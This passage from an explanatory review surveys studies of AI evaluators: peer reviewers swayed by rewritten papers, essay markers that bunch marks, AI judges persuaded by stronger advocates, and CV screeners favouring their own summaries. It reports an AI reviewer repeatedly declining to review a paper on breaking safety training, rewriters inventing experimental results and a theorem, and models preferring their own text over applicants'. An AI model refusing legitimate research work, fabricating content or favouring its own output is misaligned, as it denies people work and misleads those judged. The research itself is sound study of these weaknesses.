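Across all the single-feature rewrites, Claude Sonnet 5's scores fell by an average of 0.22 points under the standard instructions and 0.20 under the stricter ones, while the average changes for the other four models were between −0.05 and +0.16. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by about 0.20 points even when the rewrite emphasized a feature.

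Presentation still affected Sonnet 5, which gave a different score to the same science in new words. It also ranked the versions in the same order as the other reviewers, taking off 0.36 points when GPT-5.5 played a feature down. Li, Wang and colleagues do not establish why it scored the rewrites lower. The same polish could help authors at a conference that used one model and hurt them at a conference that used another.

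The effect also depended on which model rewrote the paper. Under the standard instructions, the gap for evidence framing was 0.63 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and 0.30 when GPT-5.5 did. Self-preference does not explain this, at least for GPT-5.5, which as a reviewer raised its scores by 0.09 points on average for its own played-up rewrites and by 0.17 for Opus 4.8's. Playing up more features was not reliably better, since playing up all six at once gained 0.20 points on average, less than playing up the evidence alone.

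GPT-5.5's scores also changed less with the writing than those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. Under the standard instructions, the gap for evidence framing, averaged over the two rewriters, was 0.28 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.70 for GPT-5 mini. A conference that chose GPT-5 mini to save money would therefore get reviews that depend more on the writing. The difference is large, but two models from one company are not enough to establish a general rule.

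### Strict instructions lowered the scores but not the sensitivity

An obvious remedy is to tell the AI reviewer to ignore presentation. Li, Wang and colleagues tried a version of this in half of their main experiment. They gave the reviewer strict instructions to require concrete evidence for any high rating and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

The reviewers became much harsher, and the average score for the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93. Scores fell for 95% of the papers, but their order stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of scores. If a conference accepts a fixed share of its submissions, a change like this has little effect on which papers it accepts.

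The gaps between versions did not shrink under the strict instructions either. The scope gap was 0.42 points under the standard instructions and 0.43 under the strict ones, while the novelty gap rose from 0.47 to 0.61 and the evidence framing gap from 0.46 to 0.72. Demanding concrete evidence may make reviewers more responsive to papers that repeatedly refer to their evidence, but the experiment did not test this. The direction of the change varied by model, so it is safer to conclude that the strict instructions did not work than that they reliably widened the gaps.

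The strict instructions did bring most models' scores for the original papers closer to the human ratings. Without them, all five models had scored the originals above those ratings, four of them moderately or well above and the fifth slightly. For GPT-5.5, the rank correlation with human scores also rose, from 0.53 to 0.62. A conference could see both improvements and conclude that its AI reviewer was now more reliable, even if it were still just as easy to sway.

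### Did the science stay the same?

These results assume that the rewriting models followed their instructions and did not change the science. The models could revise captions, tables and the discussion of results, and the automatic checks on citations and code could not detect if a rewrite had made a claim stronger.

The assumption is more secure for vocabulary and syntax, where the effect was close to zero, than for the three features with the largest effects. Claiming that a method works in general is different from claiming that it works in the settings tested, and a human reviewer might reasonably find the first claim more significant. Stating a comparison in the text, rather than leaving it in a table, may help a reader understand the evidence better. So some of the 0.4 to 0.6 points could be a fair response to a change in what the paper says.

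Changes in scientific content are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The rewriters were allowed to broaden a claim only as far as the evidence supported, and if they overstepped, a good reviewer should have lowered the soundness score. Yet the AI reviewers' soundness scores also tended to favour the bolder versions. To settle this, experts would need to read a sample of the pairs without knowing which version was which and judge whether the scientific content was the same.

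Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested less constrained rewriting in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. To support their case against automated reviewing, they had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026, and three models reviewed the papers before and after. Across 24 combinations of rewriter, reviewer and instructions, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. More scores rose than fell with every reviewer. Regression to the mean can't explain the average rise, because the researchers chose the papers at random rather than for their low scores.

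But part of the average 0.45-point gain may reflect AI reviewers' failure to notice fabricated science, which is arguably a worse fault than being swayed by presentation. The researchers inspected five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts. However, one paper had gained a section of invented experimental results, another a section of generic answers to hypothetical questions, and a third a new theorem that nothing in the original helped to prove. Because these five papers were chosen for their large gains, they don't show how common such additions were.

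Word counts from the same experiment make it less clear that AI reviewers reward confident writing. On average, the rewriters added 34 emphatic words such as "strong" and "robust" to each paper and removed 23, but they also added 52 hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" and removed only 29. If AI reviewers simply penalized caution, the extra hedges should have lowered the scores. Perhaps hedging a minor claim has little effect on the score when the main claim has become bolder, but counts of single words cannot show whether that happened.

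Baumann and colleagues also suggest self-preference as one reason the GPT reviewers raised scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But both of their rewriters were GPT models, so the GPT reviewers may simply have responded more to any rewriting. Li, Wang and colleagues used rewriters from two companies, which is a better test for self-preference, and their GPT-5.5 reviewer showed none.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording only the abstract raised the AI rating by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of papers. In those cases, the average gain was 1.31 points from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT-5.4 Mini.

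### Rewritten papers become more alike

If AI reviewers reward a certain way of writing, and authors use similar models to achieve it, papers should start to resemble each other. Baumann and colleagues measured this by converting each paper's abstract and introduction into a long list of numbers that represents its language and content. For two such lists a and b, the similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

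which equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity between two papers was 0.497 before rewriting and 0.529 afterwards, a rise of about 6.5%.

The study reports 6,903 pairs from 60 papers, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs, and it would take 118 to form 6,903. Each paper also appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the very small p-value overstates the certainty of the result. The size of the increase, which is modest, is more informative than the p-value.

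Baumann and colleagues warn of an "intellectual monoculture". The measurement supports a narrower claim, because it reflects phrasing as well as ideas, and two papers can share a confident tone while studying entirely different things. A more uniform style would still make abstracts less informative. Readers use an abstract to judge how sure the authors are and what is unusual about the work, which is harder if a rewriting tool has given every abstract the same shape. A conference that relied on one model would also strengthen the incentive to adopt a single style, because thousands of authors would be writing for the same reviewer. Human reviewers have different tastes, so no single style pleases all of them.

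Variety would suffer more if AI reviewers favoured some kinds of research over others. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in a simulation of academic publishing. Papers that expose weaknesses in AI systems, such as studies of bias or of attacks on safety measures, tended to keep receiving low AI scores through several rounds of revision. *LLM-REVal* then matched each such paper with one that had the same human score but proposed a new method. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the papers about weaknesses 0.48 points lower on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 lower. The pattern first appeared among papers that kept failing, so these gaps may be too large if the comparison reused those papers.

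Tone may explain some of the difference. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to get lower scores, while AI-written papers with more negative words tended to get higher ones. The AI-written abstracts were positive overall even when they contained more negative words. If tone is the cause, a researcher who reports that a popular method fails can raise the score by making the failure sound like good news. These are only correlations, though, and the two groups of papers differ in many other ways.

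In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, Sonnet 5 repeatedly failed to return a valid review of one paper about breaking the safety training of language models, so 26 planned reviews of versions of that paper are missing. The researchers suspect that the paper's examples of harmful requests triggered the model's safeguards. Such a paper would need a human reviewer even if rewriting no longer affected AI scores.

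### Do AI reviewers favour papers written by AI?

AI systems can write entire papers as well as rewrite existing ones, and two studies appear to disagree about how AI reviewers treat fully AI-written papers.

Li, Gu and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had an AI system write a matching paper from each one's keywords. Because running real experiments would have cost too much, the system predicted its results. To prevent an unfair advantage, the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the improvement reported in the matching human paper. Three models then reviewed all the papers.

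| Reviewer | Human-written papers | AI-written papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 |

The share of papers with an average score of 6 or more rose from 47% to 56% with GPT-5.5, and by more than 20 percentage points with each of the other two models. ICLR had accepted 41 of the human papers, so they were not a weak sample.

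Human annotators, by contrast, leaned toward the human papers. Two people with graduate training in computer science both judged the same 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. If they had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in four.

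The choice of pairs is also a problem, because the researchers picked the 15 in which the AI score had most favoured the AI-written paper. Luck will have contributed to those extreme differences, so any second judge, human or machine, would probably have favoured the AI papers less. The result is a reason for concern about the most lopsided AI verdicts, but it provides little evidence of how people would judge the other 85 pairs.

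Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked at what had happened at real conferences, using more than 125,000 pairings of a paper with a review from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the average ratings were:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
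|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews were 0.25 points kinder to human papers and 0.63 points kinder to AI-assisted ones, which looks like favouritism. To measure it, the researchers fitted the equation

rating = β₀ + β₁ × (AI paper) + β₂ × (AI review) + β₃ × (AI paper and AI review) + subject area + error

in which β₃ is the extra kindness of AI-assisted reviews towards AI-assisted papers. It came out at 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53.

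When Sharma and colleagues accounted for paper quality, the apparent favouritism of AI-assisted reviews towards AI-assisted papers disappeared. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. This combination can look like favouritism even if reviewers ignore how a paper was written. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI-assisted review adds 0.8 points to any weak paper and 0.2 to any strong one. If 10% of human papers and 70% of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average bonus is 0.26 points for human papers and 0.62 for AI-assisted papers, which nearly matches the observed pattern.

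The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they examined different kinds of reviews and papers. At the real conferences, people wrote the reviews with some help from a language model, while in the simulation models wrote them alone. This difference matters because Sharma and colleagues also found that wholly AI-generated reviews give ratings too similar to separate good papers from bad, and that people who use AI tools correct much of this leniency. An AI-assisted paper at a conference may also be a human study with some machine-written paragraphs, whereas the papers in the simulation were entirely machine-written and reported experiments that nobody had run.

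Bunched ratings could explain why the papers with imaginary experiments scored close to real research, but not why they scored higher, because an evaluator that can't see differences in quality should score both groups the same. Something else must have raised the AI papers' scores slightly, plausibly their style. When Li, Gu and colleagues had a language model polish 40% of the text of human-written papers while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain of 0.25 points that is about as large as the AI-written papers' advantage.

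On this reading, AI reviewers reward a style that language models produce by default, without needing to recognise or favour AI authors as such. Human authors can get it from the same tools, so those who write their own prose would be at a disadvantage. A direct test would take human-written and AI-written papers that experts had rated equally good and have models review them without human help, before and after polishing. If the reviewers reward only style, polishing the human papers should close the gap in scores.

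## Do AI markers reward style in student essays?

AI marks for university essays correlate more closely with surface features of the writing than human marks do. It is less clear whether style itself raises the AI marks, because the main study compared essays by different students and did not rewrite any of them. A Cambridge-led team of psychologists and AI researchers published that study, OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, in May 2026. The team's full analysis, published by Corsi and colleagues in October, weakens some of the May conclusions about style.

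For the study, 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays that had counted towards their degrees: 133 from Cambridge, 172 from Nottingham and 456 from Manchester Metropolitan University. The Cambridge essays were exam answers and the Manchester ones were coursework. The universities had already marked every essay. In March 2026 the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them too. They tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays, then kept the prompt that brought that model's marks closest to the human ones.

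### How closely the AI marks matched human ones

UK universities mark essays out of 100 and group the marks into five bands: 70 or more is a First, the 60s an upper second, the 50s a lower second, the 40s a third, and below 40 a fail. Band agreement is the share of essays that the AI and the human marker put in the same band. The average difference is how far apart their marks are on average, in either direction.

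Both measures can flatter a poor marker. Human markers gave 53% of the Cambridge essays a mark in the 60s, so a program that gave every essay 65 would get the band right 53% of the time. A third measure, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), corrects for this:

QWK = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement if the AI marks were shuffled among the essays)

Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1. The program that always gives 65 gets 0, because shuffling its identical marks changes nothing. Squaring the disagreements makes large ones count much more than small ones. The table shows results for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

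| University | Same band | Same band if every essay got 65 | Average difference (marks) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 53% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | about 50% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 36% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

At Manchester Metropolitan, the three models together chose the right band no more often than the program would have. Their marks still contained some information about which essays were better (QWK 0.33).

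*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's announcement, reports the team's suspicion that the universities differed because Manchester's grades were more spread out. Corsi and colleagues later tested this by calculating what the average difference between AI and human marks would be if Manchester had the same mix of grade bands as Cambridge. That removed only 0.4 marks of the 3.1-mark gap between the two universities. Even among essays with human marks in the 60s, the AI marks were off by an average of 5.4 at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments or the students' writing may explain the rest, or Manchester's human marks may be less consistent.

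This last possibility is hard to check because each essay had only one agreed human mark, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed on these essays. For pairs of human markers on psychology degrees, correlations range from 0.47 to 0.93. The AI marks at Cambridge had a rank correlation of about 0.67 with the human marks, which is within that range. The correlations at the other two universities were near or below the bottom of it.

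### Marks that bunch towards the middle

The AI marks varied much less than the human ones. Depending on the model and the university, their standard deviation was between 46% and 83% of the human figure. Across all three universities, the averages and the slope that Corsi and colleagues report give roughly

AI mark ≈ 60.9 + 0.27 × (human mark − 63.5)

An essay with a human mark of 75 would therefore get about 64 from the AI, and one with a human mark of 50 would get about 57. The first student would drop from a First to an upper second, and the gap between the two essays would shrink from 25 marks to 7. On average, the AI marks for First-class essays were 11.9 too low and those for essays below 50 were 11.6 too high, but those for essays in the low 60s were only 1.7 too low.

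Some of this is regression to the mean, which also complicated the experiments on research papers. If two people's marks have a correlation of 0.6, the second person would on average give about 70 to the essay the first marked 75, and 55 to the one the first marked 50. That 15-mark gap is still twice the AI's.

Universities can't easily correct the bunching afterwards. When the researchers stretched the combined AI marks to restore the human spread, the average error was 1.15 marks larger than when they only added a constant, because stretching also magnifies the mistakes. Warning the models about bunching in the prompt made none of them more accurate. Giving them the university's full marking criteria didn't help either, and it increased Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks. The result with the criteria casts some doubt on the assumption that an AI marker works by applying them.

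Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found more extreme bunching in bioscience. They had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year essays on seven criteria. According to their statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Luck in the human marks could hardly account for such a small difference. It does make ChatGPT's errors look larger at both ends, because only one person marked each essay and the researchers chose essays to cover the range of marks.

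Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) is based on the same study. The average AI mark was above the human average of 66.1 in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompting method, but the size and even the direction of the difference depended on the method. GPT-5.1's average was 3.6 marks below the human one when it had only the rubric, and 7.3 marks above when it marked the essays one after another in a single chat. Because the essays, the rubric and the model were the same in both cases, a university could not correct ChatGPT's marks by measuring the difference once and subtracting it.

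### Length, vocabulary and sentence complexity

The May report called AI marks "oversensitive to linguistic features". Longer essays, a wider range of words and more complex sentences were all associated with higher AI marks, but their links with human marks were mostly negligible. For the October analysis, Corsi and colleagues combined 33 features of the writing into six groups and estimated how well each group predicted the marks. Three groups reliably predicted the AI marks, and two of them also predicted the human marks. The table converts the estimates into extra marks for an essay one standard deviation above average.

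| Feature of the writing | Human marks | Combined AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| Range of vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.0 | +0.9 |

Human markers rewarded length at least as much as the AI did, so a preference for longer essays is poor evidence of a fault specific to AI markers. The clearest difference is that the AI rewarded complex sentences more, but by less than one mark. Even this difference is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect on human marks runs from about −0.8 to +0.9. Human markers may therefore reward complex sentences nearly as much as the AI does.

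The stronger evidence of oversensitivity is that the six groups of features, together with the university, explain 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. For each model alone, the figure is between 32% and 36.5%. The gap arises partly because the AI marks hardly differ between good and bad essays, so an extra mark or two for vocabulary makes up a larger share of the differences and can change the essays' order more easily. Two essays that a human places 10 marks apart are on average less than 3 apart in the AI marks, so 2 marks for vocabulary could nearly cancel the better essay's lead.

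But these are correlations, and students who reason well often write well too. A model that responded only to the quality of the argument would still give higher marks, on average, to essays with a rich vocabulary. The marking criteria at all three universities also include style, structure and presentation, so some link between these features and marks is legitimate. The pattern also varied by university. AI marks correlated more strongly than human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

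Rewriting essays in different styles without changing their meaning would show whether style itself affects the marks. When researchers made the vocabulary and syntax of research papers more sophisticated, AI review scores hardly changed, which is a reason to doubt that fancy words alone explain the essay results. Essays could be different, since students vary much more than researchers in how well they write. *Content vs. Form* (2026) describes a suitable method for essays, in which a language model rewrites each student's text at six levels of style, from weak to excellent, with instructions to keep the meaning. A model then checks that the meaning is unchanged. If an AI marker gave the six versions different marks for argument or knowledge, style would be the likely cause.

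AI markers might also let good prose raise their marks for other criteria, a form of halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI markers on public collections of essays in two languages, compared this tendency in AI and human markers. Its planned comparison suggested that the halo effect in AI markers was at or above the range for trained human raters. But in a comparison using the same marking scheme, no AI marker showed a larger halo effect than the more susceptible human rater. The paper treats the question as open.

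### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The three models in the OPRAISE study agreed with one another far more than with the human markers. When they marked an essay again, GPT-5.4 gave the same mark 84% of the time, and the other two did so at least 98% of the time. A university might take this as a sign that the marks are right, or hope to improve them by averaging several models.

Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. If each of three models has a typical error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

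typical error of the average = s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If the models' errors were unrelated, averaging their marks would cut the typical error by 42%. Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the errors after allowing for the human mark, which reduces the benefit to about 8%. In practice, the combined marks were not reliably more accurate than the best single model's at any of the three universities. The models also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester, where they agreed least with the human markers.

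Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human marks. If a tired marker gave a good essay 55, three accurate models would all appear to overmark it. The researchers can't rule this out with only one human mark per essay. The models' agreement doesn't rule it out either, because they could agree whether they had all marked the essay accurately or all rewarded its prose. Independent marks from more people would help to distinguish these explanations.

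The three models generally agreed, but they all chose the same band for only 56% of the essays. For the other 44%, the student's band would have depended on which model the university used. OPRAISE also held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, and participants were less willing to accept such variation from machines than from people. They valued assessment as a form of contact between students and teachers, and some staff and students thought AI should never decide the final mark. According to the University of Cambridge, "many" students would feel cheated if AI marked their work, but the report's word is "some", and the groups included only 11 students. More accurate marks would not answer this objection, because these students wanted a person to read their work.

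The focus groups also compared written feedback. AI feedback was three to eight times as long as the human markers' usual 100 to 200 words, but when the researchers kept the lengths similar, participants struggled to tell which was which. So a student would probably not be able to tell that an AI had written the comments on their essay.

### Studies in which AI markers matched examiners

The best results for AI marking come from school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers from mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently, which solves the main problem with the university studies. In English, the QWK between the two examiners was 0.65, while the average QWK between GPT-5.5 and the examiners was 0.75. In maths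 and science, the best models also agreed with the examiners slightly more than the examiners agreed with each other.

A model can agree with two examiners more than they agree with each other without being a better judge than both. Each examiner's mark contains some random error, so comparing two examiners involves two sources of error, while comparing an examiner with a perfectly consistent marker involves only one. If QWK behaved like an ordinary correlation, a model that measured exactly what the examiners had in common would reach √0.65, or about 0.81, with each of them. GPT-5.5's 0.75 is close to that, which is impressive for a model given only a one-line instruction and a mark scheme. But the English result covers only 899 answers to eight questions, and the researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the data.

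Fox and colleagues did not test whether changing an essay's style changed its marks. In the creative-writing question they print, 16 of the 40 marks are for technical accuracy, including a range of vocabulary and sentence structures, and the rest depend partly on tone and style. An AI marker that rewards good prose there is therefore following the mark scheme. That may be one reason the models did much better on this exam than on psychology essays, where the marker also has to judge how well a student understands the research.

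No More Marking, a company that sells AI-assisted assessment of school writing, first asked language models to give each piece of writing a mark, but this did not work well, according to the company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. Its AI judges now read two pieces at a time and choose the better one, so they can't give both a mark in the middle of the range. The company combines thousands of these choices into a scale.

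*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reviews the first year of this system. On creative writing, the AI judges agreed with human judges on 82–83% of pairs, while two human judges agreed with each other on about 85%. Guessing would give 50%, and some pairs are easy, so these figures reveal little about how the AI handles pairs of similar quality. The AI judges' scores also rose with the children's age along the curve that earlier research would predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because older children generally write more, and a judge that only counted words would probably also produce a rising curve.

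No More Marking checks for style bias informally. After each assessment, Christodoulou reads the strongest and weakest pieces, and those on which human and AI judges disagree most, looking for tricks that would earn an undeserved top mark. So far she has found no systematic one. Her review could well catch a crude trick, but it would probably miss a modest preference for polished prose, especially if the human judges share it, because then it would not produce large disagreements. No More Marking also has people make 10% of the judgements, so that human judges see every piece twice. Most of the large disagreements Christodoulou has examined were human mistakes, where a judge had pressed the wrong button or been put off a good piece by bad handwriting.

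## Does the better writer win in AI-judged legal disputes and job applications?

In experiments on hard legal cases, the more skilled advocate wins about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the AI judge. AI evaluators also usually prefer a CV summary written by a language model to one written by the applicant. Better writing explains only part of either result, because the more skilled advocates also made different legal points, and some AI-written summaries mentioned qualifications that the applicants' own summaries left out.

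### A measure of persuadability

A judge should be open to argument but should not simply side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, measured how much an AI judge's verdict depends on who argues the case.

They chose 15 appeals on which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, because advocacy should matter most in close cases. On an easy question, a competent judge should reach the right answer whatever the advocates say. They used case summaries that a language model had written from the judges' published opinions.

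Four models of differing skill acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case, and were instructed to be honest and faithful to the facts. The advocate received the facts and the central legal question for every argument, and for half of them it also received a summary of the real lawyers' points.

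In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and decided which party should win. There were 20 judges, counting the same model with more and with less reasoning as two, and 24,000 trials. Because chance decided which advocate argued which side, a judge whom the advocates did not affect would give each of them about half the wins. Persuadability is the distance from that even split:

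persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the judge's persuadability for that pairing is 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5. The judge's overall persuadability is the average across all six pairings of the four advocates.

Doubling the persuadability figure gives the minimum share of verdicts that would change if the two advocates swapped sides. A persuadability of 0.10 implies at least 20%. If the advocates make no difference to a case, each of them wins it from one side and loses it from the other, so only cases that the same advocate wins from both sides can move the win rate away from 50%.

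### How often the stronger advocate won

All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Their overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, or win rates of 58% to 70% for the more successful advocate. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, or win rates of 63% to 91%. Chance accounts for part of the lowest scores because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. Even a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 over the 600 trials behind each overall score.

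The table shows seven of the judges, with results from two further tests in the last two columns.

| Judge | Overall persuadability | Winner's share in the most lopsided pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after an argument for the other side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, long reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
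| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.20 | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Magistral Small have almost the same persuadability score, but apparently for opposite reasons. For the test in the last column, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide without any arguments, then showed it a single argument for the party it had decided against. Claude changed its verdict 11% of the time and Magistral 86%. Magistral seems to accept whatever argument it reads, so two opposing arguments roughly cancel out. A low persuadability score can therefore come from a judge that rarely changes its verdict or from one that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

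GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning is the clearest case of the latter. It had one of the lowest scores, yet 58% of its verdicts changed when the two sides appeared in the opposite order, roughly what coin tosses would produce.

The order of the parties should make no legal difference, since one side has to go first. But seven of the 20 judges had a significant bias towards one position, five towards the party that came second and two towards the party that came first. For the other 13, the effect of order is harder to separate from random variation. Suttle and Lillis compared the reversals with how consistently each model decided the cases when it saw no arguments. Claude Sonnet gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in at most about 6% of cases, well below the 18% it reversed when the order was swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time,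 so identical runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases, and the 11% it reversed may have nothing to do with order.

### Legal points or fine prose?

An advocate can win by finding a better legal point as well as by presenting the case better, so persuadability is not the same as sensitivity to presentation. Suttle and Lillis found several signs that legal content matters, but they could not say how much.

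If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, a summary of the real lawyers' points should help them catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges when the advocates had this summary, but none of the drops was statistically significant. In a more direct test, an advocate argued against itself and only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, though its share of the wins was only 51% to 68%. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did.

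Persuadability was also higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. This is what we would expect if the judges respond to legal content, because language models generally know more American law than Irish law and so should be better at telling strong arguments from weak ones in the American cases. But there were only five cases from each country, and something else about those cases may explain part of the difference.

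Suttle and Lillis also had a model classify the arguments by type. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of a law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the others, so its choice of argument may have helped it win. But advocates may turn to a law's purpose when its wording is against them. The classifying model also matched the researchers' label for the main argument only half the time.

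A comparison with human readers also gives some reason to suspect style. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate did. Something in GPT-4o's arguments probably counted against them with the AI judges but not with these two readers. However, the graduates are a weak basis for comparison because they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, little better than chance.

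Rewording the arguments without changing their content would separate the two explanations. GPT-5.1 could reword GPT-4o's arguments without adding any legal points, and the judges could then decide the same cases with each version. Any change in the win rate would be due to the prose. Suttle and Lillis compared whole arguments by different advocates, so their figures combine the legitimate influence of better legal points with the illegitimate influence of better prose.

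### Why split decisions limit the conclusions

Split decisions suit a study of persuasion, but they have no agreed right answer. If GPT-5.1 wins an appeal that GPT-4o would have lost arguing the same side, nobody can tell whether the better argument led the judge to a better or worse decision. With easy cases, researchers could count the wrong verdicts that followed eloquent arguments.

The results also provide little evidence of how often advocacy would change the verdict in ordinary cases, where the law leaves less room for it. Suttle and Lillis expect competent judges to be steady on easy questions but did not test this. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations misled models even about pictures they could interpret correctly on their own, so advocacy may sway verdicts in easy cases too.

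A comparison with human judges would help too. Better lawyers presumably win more often in real courts, but without knowing how much more often, it is unclear whether a persuadability of 0.10 is high or low for a judge. Suttle and Lillis treat the acceptable level as a political question, which depends on how a society wants its courts to treat people who argue their case badly. But they conclude that the small models that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones are, to that extent, unsuitable as judges.

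### Choices between matched CVs

Hiring experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the writing, because both versions of a CV describe the same person. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* used 2,245 CVs written by people in 24 occupations before language models were widely used. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary of 30 to 80 words for every CV, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then read the applicant's summary and its own, without the rest of the CV, and chose the stronger candidate.

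The researchers measured self-preference as a gap:

self-preference = share of choices for the model's own summary − share for the applicant's

Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by gaps of 26 to 98 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone, grammar and other measurable features of the writing, the five larger models still had gaps of 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o had the largest of these, 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time.

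These gaps probably overstate the effect of presentation, because the models could add facts. In one example, the applicant's summary mentions wanting a customer-service job, having a friendly attitude and solving network problems. GPT-4-turbo's version mentions experience in education and healthcare, a university degree and fluency in English and Twi. All of this was in the CV, but the evaluator was given only the summaries. Preferring the second one was therefore reasonable, and adjusting for style does not correct for the qualifications missing from the first.

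The researchers also ran a version in which the models only polished the applicant's summary and had to preserve the experience and qualifications in it. Self-preference was generally weaker, but for some models the gap was still more than 90 points, so extra facts are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Better writing might explain it, since clear summaries are easier to assess. To check this for the original summaries, the researchers had people compare them without knowing who had written which. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B consistently chose their own versions even where the people thought the applicant's was better.

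To estimate the effect on shortlists, the researchers simulated a vacancy with four interview places. They entered five candidates twice, once with the candidate's own summary and once with a summary written by the model doing the evaluation, and had the model rank its four finalists. An unbiased model would give each type of summary two places on average. Over 30 runs for each occupation, entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

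These percentages are somewhat ambiguous. If 60% is a ratio, AI-written entries took about 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere in the study, "more likely" refers to a gap in percentage points, and a 60-point gap would give them 3.2 places. Either way, the advantage depends on half of the entries having no AI help, and it would disappear if every applicant used the same model.

### A preference for AI text in general

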